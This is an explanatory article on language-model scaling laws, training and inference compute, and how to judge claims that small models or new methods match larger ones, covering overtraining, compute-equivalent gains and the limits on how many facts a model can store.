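# How small models match large transformers, and which efficiency gains hold as models grow

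## Background: model size, training compute and loss

A language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out this way. Since about 2020, developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, which takes more and more computation. Other researchers have looked for ways to get the same results with less. Some build small models that do as well as much larger ones at some task. Others change the training method, test the change on small models because large ones are expensive, and report that it saves computation. A few quantities are enough to judge such claims, and two short formulas connect most of these quantities.

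### Parameters, tokens and loss

A neural network is a very long sequence of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the learned numbers in that sequence. A model's size is its number of parameters, N. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens, and its 16 billion words of web text came to about 23 billion tokens. During training, at each position in the text, the network outputs a probability for every token on the list. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. After training, the parameters stay fixed. Running the trained model is called inference. The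 network computes probabilities for the next token, and a program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. It is the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the loss (7.4 for a loss of 2). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two measures as equivalent.

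A model's measured loss depends on the test text and the token list, so a loss of 2.1 in one paper and 2.3 in another may not be comparable. Loss also covers only pretraining, the first stage of making a chatbot. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ a good deal in use. Researchers still measure loss because it falls smoothly as models grow and helps them forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

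### LSTMs and transformers

Until about 2017, the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It is a recurrent network, which means it processes text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. It can use earlier text only through this memory. At every step, learned "gates" control how much of the memory to erase, what to write into it and how much of it to use for the next prediction.

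The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps the earlier tokens available instead. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the current token with all the earlier ones and mixes in information from those it scores as relevant, however far back they are. During training, chips can process a whole passage in parallel because they don't have to finish one token before starting the next.

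Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers of the same size did, but fell behind on later tokens, as one would expect if their fixed-size memory limits them.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, and the unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. To process one token, a transformer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, hence 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, the calculation that works out how to change each parameter, and this costs about twice as much again. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or

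C ≈ 6ND,

where D is the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a model that the AI company DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For comparison, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or at most about 170 Chinchillas, according to a company statement that backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed on the forum LessWrong.

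The rule is rough but good enough. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, compared the rule with detailed operation counts for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and found it off by at most 10%. The rule applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It ignores the computation needed to compare tokens with one another in attention, which becomes significant when passages are very long.

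Inference needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 140 billion FLOP for Chinchilla. Training the same model for longer does not change this figure.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, from about 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted their final losses with

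L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, with a fitted value of 1.69. It is above zero because even an ideal predictor can't always guess the next word. The loss above E is called the reducible loss, and it has two terms. A/N^a is the loss added by limiting the network to N parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^b is the loss added by stopping training after D tokens. The fitted values are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

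The formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla than for its predecessor Gopher, which used roughly the same compute. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With the fitted constants, its size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. Chinchilla has a larger size penalty, 0.08, but a data penalty of only 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94.

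These curves are flat because the exponents are small. Doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the size penalty and leaves the rest of the loss where it was. If a developer always splits the budget between N and D in the best way, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) derives that rate for any law of this shape: the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −ab/(a + b). With the constants above, the exponent is about 0.154. Cutting the reducible loss by a tenth then takes twice the compute, and the next tenth takes twice as much again. Halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The formula gives these values for the best split at each budget:

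| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.449 | 2.139 |
| 10²³ | 0.315 | 2.005 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.221 | 1.911 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 1.845 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.109 | 1.799 |

Each row costs ten times as much as the row above it and removes about 30% of what was left.

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a method that lowers the loss by 0.022, just over 1%, achieves as much as doubling the compute. A badly chosen training setting that raises the old method's loss by 1% can therefore make a new method appear to halve the compute needed, even if it saves none.

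The constants are specific to one training recipe, one dataset and one form of the formula. Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula has no E, fitted exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) combined the two penalties differently, set E at 0.5, and got 0.112 and 0.126. With a lower E, more of the loss is reducible and the exponents tend to be smaller, so exponents from papers with different formulas are not comparable.

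Even N has more than one definition. Pearce and Song (2024) point out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. This hardly matters in a large model, but the smallest network of Huang and colleagues has 60 million parameters with embeddings and 27 million without.

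A scaling law also doesn't determine how fast loss falls from year to year, because developers change their methods and data as well as their compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the losses that OpenAI published for its models on a held-out sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A plot of loss against release date cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

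### Compute-optimal training and overtraining

For a fixed compute budget C, more parameters mean fewer training tokens. A model that is too large trains on too few tokens, while one that is too small is limited by its size. Compute-optimal training uses the split that gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on size, so that a budget ten times larger would go to 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. That advice was based on flawed small-scale experiments, and Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it with equal growth of both, at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why one ratio can work for all sizes: the best ratio changes with compute only to the extent that a and b differ, and they are nearly equal. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training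 Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, a model four times its size. The optimum is broad, though. Their three estimation methods put the best size for Gopher's budget anywhere from 40 to 70 billion parameters.

The 20-token rule minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, a limit that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that serves millions of users pays for inference on every token, so it may do better to train a smaller model for longer. This is called overtraining, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives cheaper inference as the reason for it. For example, Google trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion tokens, or 857 per parameter. By 2026 overtraining was widespread. Among 257 models with published figures, Huang and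 colleagues found a median of about 6,800 tokens per parameter for dense models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion.

The formula predicts that a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 40 trillion training tokens, and 2.8 times Chinchilla's training compute, to reach Chinchilla's predicted loss. It would then use a tenth of Chinchilla's compute for each token it processed, so its total compute, including training, would fall below Chinchilla's once each model had processed about 8.5 trillion tokens for users. These figures are only rough estimates because they lie far outside the range of the original experiments. A more reliable conclusion is that extra tokens reduce the data penalty but not the size penalty, so each model size has a minimum loss that no amount of training can lower.

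### Two separate questions

Comparing two finished models on the same test is enough to show whether the smaller one matches the larger. Chinchilla beat the larger Gopher. The 7-billion-parameter model in the calculation above would match Chinchilla, but it would take more compute to train. A smaller model can therefore match a larger one without saving any training compute.

To test whether a saving measured on small models remains on large ones, researchers have to compare the two training methods over a range of compute budgets. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one's result. This gain can grow, stay level or shrink as compute increases, and a single comparison between two models is not enough to tell which.

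Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained modern transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs and with older transformers that lacked several refinements standard after 2017. The modern transformer was more efficient than either, so a smaller model could match a larger one of either older design. Its advantage over the older transformer stayed roughly constant across the whole range, but its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating that trend to the training budgets of 2017, well beyond the sizes in the experiment, gives a factor of about 77.

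## Stating an efficiency claim so that it can be checked

To check a claim that a method is "10 times cheaper" or a model "100 times smaller", a reader has to know which quantity fell, which result stayed the same and what the method or model was compared with. The reader also has to know the scale of the comparison, since an advantage like the transformer's over the LSTM can grow with compute.

### Which quantity fell

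A saving may be in parameters, training compute, inference compute, memory or money, and reducing one does not always reduce the others. The 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters but needs 2.8 times as much training compute.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it has both a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters, the ones it uses for one token. A model with 100 billion parameters in total and 10 billion active needs about as much computation per token as a dense model with 10 billion, but the server still has to hold all 100 billion in memory. Memory also depends on the number of bits per parameter. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

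FLOP counts miss some savings. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, a way to compute attention that reduces time and energy but not the number of operations. They also cite an estimate that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, provide the equivalent of a tenfold gain in pretraining compute. Those models take much more compute to run, so a claim that covers only training would overstate their efficiency.

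Monetary cost is the hardest to compare, because it depends on prices and on how often the system succeeds. The cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $1 per success, while one that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs about $0.63. Braintrust (2026), a company that sells software for testing AI systems, found that cost per attempt and cost per success rank models very differently. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 looked 10 to 100 times cheaper by tokens used, but on hard tasks this was because it failed early. On conversational tasks it was also cheap per success, at two or three cents.

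### Which result stayed the same

Equal loss is the most convenient standard for comparing training methods because researchers can measure loss at every scale. But users want models that perform tasks well, which loss measures only indirectly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, points out that nobody has a clean measurement of how gains in finished models' task performance vary with compute, especially gains from reinforcement learning. A method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss may cut the compute needed for a given level of task performance in a finished assistant by more or less than half.

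At the other extreme, a claim may cover only one task. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe a classifier at the home-rental company Airbnb that screens content for violations of one policy, on pricing and payment transparency. They fine-tuned an existing model with 2 billion "effective" parameters, training it further on examples of this task. On 10,000 held-out examples, it matched frontier models, the most capable on the market, at roughly 1% of the cost. It answered in under 100 milliseconds, within the product's limit of 200.

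This is a good claim because it names the task, the test set and the time limit, but it is narrow. The small model had specialised training, while the large ones are general systems that Airbnb used through their vendors' paid services, so the hundredfold ratio compares the cost of running one's own chip with a vendor's price. The claim gives no reason to expect the same small model to match a frontier model at writing code, or even at screening for a different policy without new training data.

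### The baseline

An old or badly tuned baseline makes any new method look good. A new model that beat GPT-3 with a hundredth of its parameters would benefit from more than six years of better data, longer training and better architectures, so the hundredfold difference in size could not be credited to any one of them.

Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can matter. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose training budgets grow each year in line with those of notable models. The efficiency gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. From their reading of the literature, they take the same models' gain over a dense transformer to be a constant factor of 2. All of the growth over the LSTM comes from using an old improvement, the switch from LSTMs to transformers, at increasing scale, so it would be badly misleading to read 63% a year as the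 speed of current research.

Gains from separate experiments also can't simply be multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues tested the changes that lead from an LSTM to a modern transformer one at a time, and the product of the individual gains was 21.7 times, but all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9 times. A developer who adopts five methods, each with a published gain of 1.5 times, should therefore not count on a combined gain of 7.6 times.

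### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

Since the gain can vary with scale, Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of training compute, f(C). The new method needs C/f(C) compute to match the performance that the old method reaches with C. A single published number, such as "a 3x gain", is the value of this function at one budget. If the new method stops improving at some loss and the old one goes on to a lower loss, f(C) is undefined from there on, because no amount of compute lets the new method catch up.

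When both methods follow power laws, f has a simple formula. Let the reducible loss be aC^(−p) for the old method and bC^(−q) for the new one, with the same test text and so the same floor E. Here a and b are coefficients that set the height of each curve, not the exponents of the earlier formula. The new method has to reach the old one's loss with compute C/f:

aC^(−p) = b(C/f)^(−q).

Rearranging gives (C/f)^q = (b/a)C^p. Taking the q-th root of both sides and solving for f gives

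f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q).

The exponent 1 − p/q determines how the gain changes as models grow. If q equals p, the exponent is zero and C drops out, so the gain is scale-independent and equals (a/b)^(1/p) at every budget. If q is larger than p, the new method's loss falls faster and the gain grows with compute. If q is smaller, the gain shrinks, and beyond some budget it is below 1, meaning the new method needs more compute than the old one. The gain is scale-dependent in both of these cases.

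Whether a gain depends on scale determines how much testing a method needs. Forethought notes that one measurement would be enough if a gain were somehow known in advance to be scale-independent, while a scale-dependent gain could be 2x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000x at 10²⁵. In the formula, that increase corresponds to a ratio p/q of 0.73. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, which give nearly the same ratio, 0.72.

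Much smaller differences in the exponent still matter. Suppose the old method has p = 0.05 and a new method shows a twofold gain in a small experiment at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The table gives the gain at larger budgets for three possible values of q.

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Gain if q = 0.055 | Gain if q = 0.050 | Gain if q = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
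| 10²² | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| 10²⁴ | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.43 |

If the old method uses 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of 7 means that the new method needs 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to match it, and a gain of 0.43 means that it needs 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With q = 0.045, the new method stops saving compute at about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, well below the compute used to train Chinchilla.

The experiment at 10¹⁸ FLOP cannot distinguish these cases, and adding a second one at 10¹⁷ would barely do so. If q = 0.055, the new method's reducible loss would be 2.6% below the old method's at 10¹⁷ FLOP and 3.7% below it at 10¹⁸. If q = 0.045, it would be 4.2% below at 10¹⁷ and 3.1% below at 10¹⁸. In both cases the advantage changes by about one percentage point, and a slightly wrong learning rate could cause a change that large by itself.

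For the same reason, "scale-independent" usually means that researchers saw no clear change over the range they tested. Gundlach and colleagues fit an exponent of 0.089 to the older transformer and treat the modern transformer's gain over it as constant. That is reasonable for their experiments, but if the exponents fitted to the two transformers were exact, the gain would be 1.8 times larger after a millionfold increase in compute.

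Long extrapolations are even more fragile. One extrapolation, based on models of at most 29 million parameters and some estimates from other papers, gives a total gain over the LSTM of 3,360 times at 2023 training budgets. If the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP is held fixed and the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents changes by 25% in either direction, the estimate ranges from 485 to 35,860. The direction of the trend stays the same, but the estimated gain is accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

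### Small errors in loss, large errors in compute

Experimenters measure loss and then convert it into compute, and the conversion magnifies every error. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give the rule for small changes. If loss is proportional to C^(−α), then

dC/C = −(1/α) · dL/L.

Exponents for language models can be as low as 0.05. The factor 1/α is then 20, so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute. The rule is a linear approximation, and the exact power law gives 1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49, or 49%.

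That version leaves out the irreducible loss. With that term, cutting the loss by a given percentage takes a larger multiple of compute for large models, because less of their loss is reducible. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, lowering the total loss by 2% takes 1.9 times the compute at 10²² FLOP and 3.4 times at 10²⁴. The same percentage error in measured loss therefore distorts comparisons of large models more than comparisons of small ones.

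Papers can report very different efficiency gains when the underlying difference in loss is small. Qiu and colleagues cite two studies of Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). One found that Muon doubled training efficiency on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the other found a gain of only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If loss scales with compute at an exponent of 0.05, that gap corresponds to about 3% in loss. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the choice of hyperparameters, the training settings that a developer picks by hand, such as the learning rate. Reporting the two losses as well as the ratio lets readers see how small the measured difference was.

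### A banking benchmark at 7% of the cost

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026), published by O'Reilly on 4 December 2026, describes an experiment on a benchmark of banking tasks. Different models can fail in different ways when given the same instructions, so Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model.

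The end-to-end inference cost fell, which is the bill for running the models on a task from start to finish. A fall to seven per cent is a saving of about 14 times. The experiment used existing models, so this saving does not apply to training compute. The result also does not show that a model with a fourteenth of the parameters is as good, because prices do not track parameter counts and one configuration still calls a larger model when the work gets hard. The article gives results for three budget settings, so the saving depends on how much the user wants to spend and what success rate is acceptable.

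Routing, which passes hard cases to a larger model, can save a lot of money even if no small model is as good as the large one. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) built a router that picks the cheapest model likely to get a request right. They designed it for systems that call software tools, whose developers tend to use large models by default and overspend. What a router saves depends on the mix of requests. If Nambiar's larger model were the frontier model itself, and every task cost the same to run on it, a total bill of 7% would mean that fewer than 7% of the tasks went to it. A bank with harder requests would have to send more and pay more.

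The success rate stayed equal on held-out tasks, which were not used to adapt the instructions. Holding tasks out is sensible because instructions can easily fit the quirks of the examples they were written for. But the tasks all come from one benchmark in one field, and their number limits how precisely they can show that two systems match. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 70%, two equally good systems will often differ by several points, and occasionally by as much as 13. If better instructions help a cheap model, they may also help the frontier model, so a fair comparison adapts the instructions for both with equal care.

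The 7% excludes developer time, which can be the larger expense at low volume. Suppose the frontier model costs $1 per task and adapting the instructions costs $20,000 in developer time. Each task then saves $0.93, so the work pays for itself after about 21,500 tasks. A bank with a million requests a year would recover the money in about eight days, while one with a thousand would need more than 21 years. Developers may also have to repeat the work when a vendor replaces a model.

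The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark includes one, but in a real bank, a wrong answer to a customer may go unnoticed for weeks. If employees have to check the results by hand, the comparison should include their wages.

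## How small a general model can be: longer training and the limit on stored facts

Airbnb's classifier and Nambiar's banking system each do one kind of work. A general model has to handle whatever its users ask, so its developers can leave out less. They can make up for a smaller size by training longer, but only up to a point. A smaller model can also store fewer facts.

### Trading parameters for training tokens

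Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla with a 7-billion-parameter model of the same design, trained on the same kind of text. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.247. The smaller model's size penalty is 0.183, which leaves 0.064 for the data penalty. Solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.064 for D, the number of training tokens, gives the 40 trillion of the earlier calculation, at 2.8 times Chinchilla's training compute.

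Below that size, the amount of data needed rises steeply. At 3.5 billion parameters the size penalty is 0.231, which leaves only 0.015 for data, and the model would need about 6,300 trillion tokens. At 2.9 billion the size penalty alone uses up the whole 0.247, so no amount of data is enough.

These figures depend heavily on the constants, and the constants have a known fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They dropped five outliers, fitted the same formula again and got

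L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

With these constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157. A model a tenth of its size, with 7 billion parameters, has a size penalty of 0.182 even with unlimited data, so it cannot match Chinchilla. The smallest model that could has about 10.7 billion parameters.

The table shows how many tokens each model size needs to match Chinchilla, and how much training compute that takes as a multiple of Chinchilla's. The middle column uses the exponents 0.3392 and 0.2849, which Hoffmann and colleagues rounded to 0.34 and 0.28 in their paper.

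| Model size | Published constants | Same constants, unrounded | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 2.4 trillion tokens, 0.84x | 2.6 trillion, 0.92x | 3.6 trillion, 1.3x |
| 14 billion | 7.4 trillion, 1.1x | 10 trillion, 1.5x | 137 trillion, 20x |
| 7 billion | 40 trillion, 2.8x | 106 trillion, 7.6x | impossible |
| Smallest possible size | 2.9 billion | 3.9 billion | 10.7 billion |

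Rounding alone moves the requirement for the 7-billion-parameter model from 106 trillion tokens to 40 trillion.

The refitted constants are more reliable than the published ones. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged the errors of the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The published constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, which is why the table shows a 35-billion-parameter model matching Chinchilla with less compute. The refitted constants imply about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods and with the ratio they used to train Chinchilla.

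Even so, 10.7 billion is a rough figure. The calculation subtracts one small number from another of similar size and then raises the result to a power of about 3. With the published constants, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 15 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion if the target loss were 1% higher, and 143 trillion if it were 1% lower. The fitting procedure also involves arbitrary choices. It starts from a grid of 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the best result, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the grid's limits and spacing as entirely heuristic.

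### Counting the cost of use

How far a developer should go depends on how much people will use the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss that the model has to reach and looked for the size N and training tokens D that minimise

6ND + 2N·T,

where T is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. If T is small, the 20-token rule is nearly optimal. As T grows, the second term favours a smaller N. Take a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters that will process 10 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a model with 13.6 billion parameters, trained on 2.84 times as much data, would reach the same loss with 28% less compute in total.

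They used the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, but the result still holds after those constants are corrected. With the refitted constants, the same swap takes 3.0 times the data and saves about 41%. The larger model needs less training under these constants, so inference makes up a larger share of its total.

Training a smaller model for longer can reduce cost by a larger percentage than it reduces operations. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend most of that time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips run at 50% of their capacity in training and at 1% when generating text. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.3% more operations than the smaller model of equal quality that needs the fewest, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

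The method requires a forecast of lifetime use before training starts, which Bian, Yu and colleagues consider impractical (*Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture*, 2025). They also show that models with the same number of parameters can run at different speeds. Changing the proportions of a 3-billion-parameter network let it generate up to 42% more tokens per second than Meta's Llama 3.2 of the same size, with slightly better accuracy.

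### Training runs far beyond the usual ratio

Hoffmann and colleagues rarely trained on more than about 100 tokens per parameter, so the calculations above extrapolate far beyond that range. Sardana and colleagues tested longer runs with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and some of the others on up to 1,000. Loss kept falling throughout, and so did errors on a broad set of benchmarks.

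They take this as evidence against a "critical model size", an earlier proposal that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never catch up. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a formula with a floor also predicts that loss keeps falling at these ratios. For a model with 150 million parameters, the refitted constants predict a drop of about 0.10 between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, even though they also imply that the model could never match a much larger one. To test for a floor, researchers would have to train small models until their loss either matched that of a given larger model or visibly levelled off above it.

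When Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters, it overestimated how much very long training helps. The estimate of forty trillion tokens is therefore more likely too low than too high.

Their fits also reveal how little such data says about the floor. In a compute-optimal model, the data penalty is a/b times the size penalty, where a and b are the exponents for parameters and data. The reducible loss is then (1 + a/b) times the size penalty. A model k times smaller has a size penalty k^a times larger, and with unlimited data it has no other penalty, so the largest possible cut is

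k = (1 + a/b)^(1/a).

The limit on how much smaller a matching model can be does not depend on the original model's size, provided the original is compute-optimal. The refitted constants put the limit at about 7 times smaller, and the published constants at about 10 times. Sardana and colleagues' fit to all their runs gives 22 times, and their fit to runs of at most 100 tokens per parameter gives roughly 400 times.

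The formula is much more reliable near the ratios researchers have tested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its advice on how to split a training budget. Halving Chinchilla's size would take 0.84 to 1.3 times the training compute under the three sets of constants in the table. A fivefold cut would take 1.1 to 20 times, and a tenfold cut is possible under only some of the sets.

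### Why new small models beat old large ones

Small models released since 2023 have nonetheless overtaken much larger predecessors on many benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the scaling law, because its constants hold for one recipe and one dataset, and developers have changed both. With the refitted constants, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the old recipe could not match Chinchilla on any amount of data. If better data and a better architecture lowered both penalties by 30%, it could match Chinchilla after 6.7 trillion tokens, using about half of Chinchilla's training compute.

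Developers have also trained models for much longer. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 70B was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast small models are improving. They trained six reference models of 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a formula for their loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then fitted a curve relating loss to benchmark score, using some larger models as well. For each of 29 open models, they estimated how large a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would have to be to match its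 score. A model's "capability density" is this estimated size divided by its actual size.

Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, so it scored like a reference model less than a tenth of its size. Two models from 2024, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, reached about 3. Xiao and colleagues fitted a trend to the highest densities, found that it doubled about every 3.3 months, and named it the densing law. In their main example, a 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM model from February 2024 matched or beat Mistral-7B, released four months earlier.

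The trend is real, but the doubling time is doubtful. Longer training raises a model's density, because the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to more and better data. Density can therefore rise without any fall in training compute.

The conversion from score to size also exaggerates small differences. The reference formula fixes the training data at 1 trillion tokens, which limits how low the loss can go at any model size. As a model's estimated loss approaches that limit, the equivalent reference size goes to infinity, for the same reason that the token requirement rises without limit near the floor.

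Contamination is another problem. If a model's training text includes benchmark questions or close imitations of them, the model scores higher without being more capable in general. To limit this, Xiao and colleagues tested only base models, before any instruction training, but they concede that many developers already mix such material into pretraining. The line runs through the highest-scoring models at each date, and inflated scores are most likely to appear among those.

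*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) gives a more recent example of what people infer from the law, that a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023 on MMLU. A tenfold cut in three years is a large gain, but it corresponds to a doubling about every 11 months. Doubling every 3.3 months would give a cut of almost 2,000-fold over the same period.

### How many facts fit into a parameter

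Better training can teach a small model to reason or write code more reliably, but even a well-trained model can't work out facts such as the year a particular museum opened, so it has to store them.

Researchers measure storage in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Li estimates that a founding year takes 9 bits if it could be any of about 500 years. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on synthetic facts, each with a subject, an attribute and a value, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). Because they controlled the data, they could calculate how many bits it contained and how many the trained model had learned. The models could learn up to about 2 bits per parameter, even with each parameter stored in only 8 bits.

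Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found in *How much do language models memorize?* that transformers can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. For this measurement they used uniformly random sequences, which have no patterns, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

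The figures differ because the experiments count different things. Morris and colleagues count everything a model retains about strings it cannot compress. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts a model has learned from sentences and can reproduce when asked, so some of the network must process the language and link each name to its attributes. Their lower figure is the better guide for ordinary facts. In both experiments capacity is proportional to size, so a model with a tenth of the parameters can hold a tenth as much.

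At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Real models of that size store far less. Their training text contains much besides encyclopaedic facts, and it mentions many facts only a few times. Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia.

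Longer training does not raise the limit on how many facts a model can store. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they reach capacity, and that with still more data they memorise less of each example and rely more on general patterns. Overtraining a small model should therefore keep improving its general skills after it stops adding to the model's stock of facts.

### Factual recall in models of different sizes

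Li tested whether recall of facts follows size in practice, using a benchmark of 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, from the capital of Portugal to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size alone explained 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted recall better than the active count did. Such a model saves computation on each token but still needs its full size to store facts.

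Li then asked whether newer models store more facts than older ones of the same size, and ran the same analysis on developers' published scores for other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Open models | Change per month at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | difficult science questions | 30 | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions with more reasoning | 25 | +0.82 points |
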